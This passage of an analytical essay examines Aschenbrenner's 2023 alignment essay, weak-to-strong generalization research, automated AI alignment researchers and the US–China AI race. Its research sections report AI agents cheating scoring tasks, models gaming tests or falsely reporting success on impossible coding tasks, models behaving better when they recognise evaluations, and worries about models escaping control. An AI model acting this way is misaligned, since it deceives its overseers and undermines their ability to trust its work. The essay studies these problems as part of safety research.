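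- The large models had probably seen similar tasks in human writing. A superhuman model's most important knowledge may not appear in any text, which could make it harder to draw out.
- Nobody knows how developers will build superhuman models, and those models may learn in different ways from current ones.

One could also object that a PGR of 0.8 would still be a poor safety record. In the example above, it means 84% accuracy, and an average doesn't show which mistakes remain. The students also had no reason to give wrong answers on purpose. The experiment tests whether a model can learn correctly despite unintentional errors in its labels, which is a different problem from a model that has acquired its own goals.

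*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) clarifies when the effect should occur by deriving theoretical limits on how well the student can do. The weak supervisor has to be fairly accurate and well calibrated, meaning that it is right about as often as its confidence suggests, and the student must not train for too long on the weak labels. Developers can control the length of training, but the requirement for the supervisor is a serious restriction, because people looking at a million lines of code written by a superhuman model may be neither accurate nor aware of how inaccurate they are.

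### What critics said about solvability

Jan Kulveit, who had objected to the EA Forum's promotion of the essay, thought Aschenbrenner was inconsistent about whether lying that no human can detect is continuous with ordinary lying. If it is, researchers can study it in current models, but otherwise they can learn little about it from experiments on those models. Kulveit himself thought that the problem is somewhat continuous, but that many solutions which keep a human in the loop are not, and break down. He also denied that all progress in deep learning had come from hacks and intuition.

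Aschenbrenner can accept most of this. He proposes looking for methods that don't need a human in the loop, and weak-to-strong experiments reproduce the gap between supervisor and model at a scale researchers can study now. It is still unclear whether they reproduce it well enough, and most of the differences listed above are places where continuity could fail.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, rejected the essay's central premise that alignment is solvable. In a comment on the EA Forum copy of the essay, he wrote that people, companies and countries aren't aligned with one another, let alone with the other animals that advanced AI will affect. He argued that there is therefore no single set of values for an AI to be aligned with, and he saw compelling reasons to think alignment is impossible even in principle.

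Aschenbrenner wanted AI that does what its operator says, and conflicts between operators don't make that impossible, so Miller's objection, though strong, applies to a different goal. Another commenter, yefreitor, agreed with Miller that alignment with all sentient beings was probably impossible, but thought that a superintelligence aligned with almost any psychologically normal person would still be an acceptable outcome. Mo Putera suggested that people were talking past each other because they confused whether anyone can aim a superintelligence at all with what they should aim it at. Miller replied that he expected both to be hard.

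Miller's practical worry still applies under the narrower definition. He feared that belief in a solution would encourage companies to push ahead and reassure politicians and the public that clever people were handling the problem, without making anyone safer. He put the burden of proof on the optimists, which seems fair because Aschenbrenner's main argument removes a reason for pessimism without giving a reason for confidence.

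Brian Tomasik raised a difficulty that also applies to obedience. He could imagine people controlling several generations of AI, with each generation helping to control the next, but he could not imagine that the last AI in a long chain would still care about human goals. He pointed out that our fish ancestors' descendants differed little from one generation to the next, yet people now care about things that no fish ever did. Obedience has one advantage over inherited values, because living people can give each generation fresh instructions, but this works only while they can still tell whether the AI is following those instructions.

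Greg Colbourn doubted that an approach based on experiments could ever be good enough. He said a superintelligent AI might carry out a million requests safely and then start an unstoppable disaster on the next one. The arithmetic supports his concern if one failure is enough. If each request independently has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a million requests is about 63%. He wanted mathematical proof of safety, didn't expect machine learning to provide it, and called for a global moratorium on AGI that year.

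Engineers do run dangerous systems without proofs. They add independent safeguards, so that a single fault rarely becomes a disaster, and they learn from accidents. Colbourn's argument is strongest where an AI could defeat every safeguard at once, because then there may be no accident to learn from. Burns and colleagues accepted part of his point in the weak-to-strong paper. They wrote that good benchmark scores wouldn't be enough for high-stakes use, which would need extremely reliable methods and an understanding of when and why those methods work.

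Alignment could also be solvable but not soon enough. *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, a reply to his 2024 series, argues that some people should work on alignment, but that success in time is too unlikely for anyone to base their plans on it. The 2023 argument doesn't rule this out, and Aschenbrenner's own expectation of very fast progress makes the concern more pressing.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

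If time is short, the best hope may be that AI can do alignment research itself. In 2023 Aschenbrenner worried that automation would favour capabilities research, where an AI can simply work on raising a benchmark score. Anthropic's researchers have since shown that progress on some alignment problems can also be measured by a score that an AI can work on raising.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The experiment used two small open models and a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot replies. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. One of their methods, which scored 0.93, used CCS, Burns's 2022 method, to help decide which of the weak supervisor's labels to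 trust. CCS was therefore useful as one component among several, even though it is unreliable as a truth detector.

The results didn't always carry over. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, and that the next best made coding performance worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Some agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the student to pick it, ignoring the supervisor. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries.

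A more basic limit is that the agents could submit unlimited attempts to a server that held the correct answers and scored each one. They repeatedly checked their results against strong labels to find a way to train a model on weak ones. People who supervise a superhuman system won't have that server, so the result shows that AI can search for methods very efficiently, but gives much less evidence about whether the methods would work on such a system.

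In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied the same approach to ten familiar faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain small open models and tried to improve the models' scores on several tests at once. The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

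For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The safety researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

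Another of their experiments is closer to the situation Aschenbrenner had in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The training used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the two models were almost equally capable, and the audit covered only faults that people already knew how to look for.

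Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why success on such tasks may not extend to the rest of the work, even if the AI doesn't sabotage the research. Someone eventually has to decide whether all the evidence together shows that the next system is safe, and human judgement about this is unreliable in ways that people can't easily correct. An AI trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that its reviewers are least likely to notice, and may also make some that no human would think to check for.

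Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how results combine. If five independent tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. But if the tests share a blind spot because the same AI designed them, all five could miss it one time in ten. In alignment, this error might not come to light until a dangerous system is released, whereas in most sciences later work would reveal it.

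Anthropic's partial answer is that today's models may lack research taste, an intuitive sense of which ideas will work, but might make up for it by running very many cheap experiments. It adds that if the models found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many subjects, developers could use those methods to train AI to judge research that has no simple score. So far the methods have not transferred that reliably, and current models still misreport their own work. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic and OpenAI showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

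Test scores could also mislead if a model recognises when it is being evaluated and behaves better than it otherwise would. Chen and colleagues guarded against this in their work on Opus by rejecting any training data that made the model more aware of being tested. Without such a check, an automated researcher could raise a model's alignment score by teaching it to recognise evaluations.

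## How the essay sits between effective altruism and the race with China

Aschenbrenner was worried about China well before he wrote the essay. In October 2020 he published a magazine article, part of which he put on his blog as *The Risks of Stagnation*. He argued that economic growth makes humanity safer in the long run, because people spend more on protecting their lives as they grow richer. Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen's blog, recommended the article in *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020). Thingfinder's *Those concerned for posterity should respond with a unified voice* (2020) quotes a passage in which Aschenbrenner noted that some effective altruists were promoting longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. He thought making people richer could achieve much the same as changing their values. In *Burkean Longtermism*, an early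 post named after the 18th-century conservative Edmund Burke, he sympathised with his "hardcore" longtermist friends but distrusted bold schemes for steering the distant future, and preferred to guard against old dangers such as war, plague and tyranny. His list of further concerns began with "the threat of authoritarian China", and he mentioned AI only as something his friends thought about.

Aschenbrenner was already worried that China would get AGI first when he published the essay in March 2023. On its own, the essay reads like the work of an effective altruist who had only begun to notice China. It mentions China in one clause, about a lab that might have to release a doubtful system "e.g. to beat China", and authoritarianism in a footnote. But his companion post from the same day, *Want to win the AGI race?*, opens with the fear that China will get there first. He wrote that he really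 didn't want "Xi Jinping Thought to rule the world".

### Why alignment might decide the race

In the companion post, Aschenbrenner argued that AGI could allow economic growth of more than 30% a year. At 30%, an economy would be nearly 14 times as large after a decade, so a country that built AGI first might gain a decisive advantage. He thought China was a few years behind and that American controls on chip exports would slow it further, but he still saw a real danger of global authoritarianism.

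Many people who share this fear conclude that American labs should hurry and worry less about safety. Aschenbrenner thought this would fail in practice, because nobody would let a lab deploy an AGI that people believed had, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity.

Aschenbrenner used the covid pandemic as evidence that society would react to AGI. In February 2020 he and others were frightened and despaired that society was paying no attention, but a few weeks later the United States went into lockdown. He thought people who forecast AGI make the same mistake when they imagine today's world with one very powerful model added and forget that everyone else will respond to it. By March 2023 Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot had been on the front page of the New York Times, and most people polled feared AI and wanted it regulated like medicines. He expected much scarier demonstrations, perhaps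 of an AI designing a bioweapon. He wrote that the response would probably be a "dumpster-fire" but also intense, and that it might be too cautious, like the lockdowns.

A lab could then have a finished AGI and be unable to use it. Aschenbrenner wrote that alignment could be the "binding constraint", the limit that would hold a lab back even if it had more chips or better algorithms. The ambiguity he criticized in the labs' plan is therefore also a commercial problem, because a lab that can only answer "probably not" when people ask whether its system will go haywire may never get permission to deploy it. The argument doesn't depend on fear of extinction, since businesses would be unlikely to run GPT-7 across the economy if they couldn't stop it breaking the law. He added in a footnote that even a 50% chance of such a barrier would make alignment extremely valuable.

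The argument resembles Aschenbrenner's work on growth, in which danger also leads people to spend more on safety. Suppose a society faces a 0.2% risk of catastrophe every year for the 200 years it needs to become rich enough to remove the danger. Its total risk is about 33%. If faster growth raises the yearly risk to 0.3% but shortens the dangerous period to 100 years, the total falls to about 26%. If growth stops halfway, the society stays exposed until a catastrophe happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner still defend a version of this argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), for a world in which some risky technology already exists.

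Societies take decades to grow richer, though, and Aschenbrenner thought AI might go from human-level to vastly superhuman in under a year. In the companion post, he expected fear, rather than wealth, to drive society's response. Fear can change policy within weeks, as it did in March 2020, and he called society's likely response a big reason for his optimism about AI risk in general.

Labs would need to convince people that their systems are safe, which is easier than making them safe. The public would be like the raters in RLHF, who reward whatever looks good to them. Aschenbrenner asked for a solution clear enough to produce a consensus that it works, but a lab with billions of dollars at stake could also win that consensus with a persuasive but wrong argument. The need to convince people is also a barrier to deployment, but Aschenbrenner attributes most of the existential risk to the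 systems that the first AGIs go on to build, and a lab could use an AGI to build those without releasing it to anyone.

Fear of China could also weaken the barrier. People accept risks in wartime that they would refuse in peacetime, so a public that believes it is about to lose to a dictatorship may tolerate a 10% chance of disaster. In October 2023, a reader called Agrippa raised a related objection under the EA Forum copy of *Want to win the AGI race?*. Agrippa was concerned about the post's "arms race accelerationism messaging", given Aschenbrenner's position, and thought such messaging had a very bad record with nuclear weapons. Agrippa also asked who the intended audience was, and whether the heads of AI companies were really China hawks who would slow down only to beat China.

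The objection seems right about the danger, because although the companion post is an argument for safety, a reader who accepts its first half, about losing to China, can easily drop the second. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) makes the harsher charge that Silicon Valley uses the contest with China to resist attempts to limit its power. But fear of China can also support caution. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, argues that labs should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving itself, and the American labs could not slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

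### AGI as a weapon

Aschenbrenner went further in April 2023, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*. Cowen had argued that nobody could predict the dangers of AI and that the world should broadly go ahead with it. He wanted historical reasoning instead of the "nine-part arguments" common among people who worry about AI. Aschenbrenner replied that AGI would in effect be the most powerful weapon ever made, because it would be like having 100 million of the world's smartest researchers to help build a bioweapon.

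Aschenbrenner drew two lessons from history. The first was that the United States must beat China. "All paths to safe AGI flow through American hegemony", he wrote. His reason was that the free world had barely held off totalitarianism twice in the previous century, and he had used almost the same words about Nazism and Stalinism in *Burkean Longtermism*. He added that he grew up in Berlin, with one parent from East Germany and one from the West. The second lesson came from the Cold War, when false alarms nearly set off nuclear launches. A country that builds such a weapon must be able to control it reliably, and he presented alignment as the same problem of command and control.

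His proposals were milder than this language suggests. He again used covid as a model, this time for policy. The public had argued over whether to lock down permanently or let the virus spread, while the most useful response was to develop vaccines quickly. For AI, he repeated the essay's call for an Operation Warp Speed for alignment and asked for independent tests of powerful models before deployment. If testers found that a model could help build bioweapons, or copy itself and survive on the internet, the lab would hold it back unless it passed safety checks. The labs would agree to all this voluntarily. Aschenbrenner didn't trust the regulators of the time to write good rules, and he thought private money could pay for the alignment programme without relying on "dysfunctional government".

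Aschenbrenner rejected a pause partly because he thought it would be unstable. An arms agreement can last if a country gains little by breaking it. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, and a few secret extra ones would have made no difference. With AI, better chips and algorithms made it easier every year to build a powerful model, so if the leading labs stopped, someone else could soon overtake them. He also thought a six-month pause in 2023 would waste what might be the only chance to pause, at a time when existing models weren't catastrophically dangerous. But he allowed for a later pause if there was clear evidence of an imminent threat and alignment researchers were in a position to use the time.

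### What had changed by June 2024

The contest with China is central to Aschenbrenner's argument in Situational Awareness, the series he published in June 2024. The table compares the series with his essay and posts from spring 2023.

| | Spring 2023 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | A "large chance" that AI would matter as much as the industrial revolution, but doubts about full automation | AGI plausible by 2027, and billions of vastly superhuman AI agents by the end of the decade |
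| Risk | About a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from AI within 20 years | Misalignment "probably not the biggest AI risk" |
| Who should act | Private funders and the AI labs, with independent testing | A US government project |
| The labs' alignment plan | An embarrassment, suitable only as a fallback | The default, which he expected mostly to work for the first somewhat superhuman systems |

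His view of who should act changed the most. In 2023 he wanted to keep the government at a distance. A year later he wrote that no lab had shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and that the labs' safety committees were "pretty meaningless". He compared handling the arrival of superintelligence to running a war, and thought deciding to build each new generation of AI should be as serious as deciding to launch a military operation. His year at OpenAI may explain part of this change. His shorter timeline probably mattered too, because voluntary rules need time to spread and he now expected to have little.

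It is harder to say whether he had become less afraid of misalignment. The 5% estimate covered existential catastrophe from AI in general, while in the 2024 remark he only ranked misalignment below other dangers, so he could have believed both at once. Those dangers included new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and authoritarian rule that might last for billions of years. The prospect of a sudden jump to superintelligence still terrified him, and he thought the world was "counting way too much on luck".

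His better opinion of the labs' plan was also limited to the first systems somewhat smarter than people. In a footnote he called muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan", though possibly the only one available. He had held a similar view in 2023, when he wanted something better to replace this fallback. By 2024 he no longer expected to get it.

Aschenbrenner already held much of the rest of this position in April 2023, when he called AGI a weapon, said that the United States must win, and warned that people badly underrated espionage. His 2024 series repeats the argument that a treaty would be too easy to break. It also reuses the essay's scene of a lab with ambiguous safety results, but in this version China has stolen the lab's model and is "right on our heels". He proposed to train superintelligence in data centres cut off from outside networks. This would help to keep spies out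 and stop a disobedient model from escaping, so alignment and national security are partly the same practical problem.

The essay differs from the other texts partly because of its audience. It was for people who already took existential risk seriously, so Aschenbrenner could leave authoritarianism to a footnote. In the reply to Cowen, he put China and the Cold War in the main text and the 5% estimate in a footnote that he jokingly told Cowen not to read. In another footnote he says that he was aiming for persuasion, "not LessWrong karma". But he didn't hide his views on China from effective altruists, since he put the companion post on the EA Forum the day it appeared. He seems to have had one set of beliefs and changed the emphasis to suit the reader. The move to a government project was more than a change of emphasis, because it contradicts what he had told Cowen.

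That project is also hard to reconcile with *Burkean Longtermism*, where he had urged scepticism towards radical plans that rest on one person's view of the future. Building superintelligence under government control because of a forecast about 2027 looks like such a plan. He could answer that resisting tyranny was among the old and well-tested aims he had always endorsed, but that supports the goal much better than the method.

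He has kept to a similar timetable since. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports that in a letter of 24 November 2026 to investors in his hedge fund, he predicted full superintelligence in 2028. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September. He told Stephen Witt of the New Yorker, in *After a Record Loss, Leopold Aschenbrenner Is Still Betting Everything on A.I.* (2026), that 2027 would be the last year in which modern life still felt "a little normal". Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes Witt's list of Aschenbrenner's 2024 predictions that have come true: spending on AI infrastructure has come to rival the American defence budget, Chinese spies have targeted AI companies, and AI has outperformed people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. These successes support Aschenbrenner's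 judgement about the pace of AI and the interest of foreign spies, but they are not evidence that alignment is as tractable as he thought.

### Bensinger's case against the race

Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed with a surprising amount of the 2024 series. He thought superintelligence was probably 5 to 15 years away, that it could kill everyone, and that its developers weren't serious enough about the danger. He disagreed with Aschenbrenner about whether anyone could control it. If no one could, he argued, the country that built it first would gain no military advantage, because it would be starting a doomsday device that would destroy that country along with everyone else.

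Bensinger also compared what each plan demands of governments. Aschenbrenner's requires the United States to understand the danger, take charge of the technology, make several scientific breakthroughs in a few years and then get a large bureaucracy to apply them almost perfectly. He likened this to opening a thirty-digit combination lock. Bensinger's own plan was for an international alliance to ban AI smarter than people, starting by confining advanced development to a limited number of monitored computing centres. He pointed out that governments often ban things and could overreact somewhat without ruining this plan. Bensinger saw little sign that China's leaders wanted AGI badly, and thought Aschenbrenner was imagining a race into existence and then looking for a complicated way to survive it.

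The comparison is fair up to a point, but a ban also has to last. Aschenbrenner would reply that each government would fear the other was cheating, and that whichever one cheated could gain permanent dominance. A ban's prospects depend heavily on how much computing power superintelligence needs. If it needs enormous data centres, inspectors can monitor them and a treaty looks more feasible. If better algorithms reduce that requirement enough, a ban becomes very hard to enforce, but the United States would also struggle to keep the technology to itself.

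The two men also estimate the danger very differently. If the chance of catastrophe is near the 5% that Aschenbrenner gave in 2023, someone who greatly fears Chinese dominance could reasonably prefer to compete. Bensinger expected that, if the field continued as it was, building superintelligence would normally kill everyone. On that view, almost any delay is worth attempting, even if the treaty probably fails.

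### Society's reaction by late 2026

Aschenbrenner was right that people would start to pay attention. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) describes how existential risk went from a fringe worry to the centre of conversation in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post that drew 159 million views. Until then, Newton writes, the mainstream had largely dismissed the danger as a fantasy. The change therefore took longer than Aschenbrenner suggested in March 2023, when he wrote in the companion post that AI safety was already "going mainstream".

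Public concern has not yet become the barrier he predicted. AI companies have continued to release more capable models without a solution to alignment that everyone accepts. The equivalent of the covid lockdowns may still come. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are planning for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. They reportedly believe that no regulation can pass before then, and want to influence the rules that politicians would turn to afterwards. Aschenbrenner's argument needs the fear to arrive before deployment, because a reaction that begins only after an irreversible disaster comes too late.

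The best support for Aschenbrenner's "binding constraint" comes from inside the labs. He had listed employee pressure among the forces that would make alignment impossible to ignore, and Coxon's resignation is an example of such pressure. In *An Alien Mind*, as paraphrased by Mowshowitz (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called alignment the core problem of AI research and said that the company will hold back further scaling as needed. Pachocki added that OpenAI can't do this alone and that enforcing safety standards will take international coordination, which Aschenbrenner had considered unrealistic.

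Pachocki's promise goes further than the barrier in the companion post, because it covers building a more powerful model as well as releasing one. But OpenAI decides when holding back is needed, and a lab that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to delay that decision.
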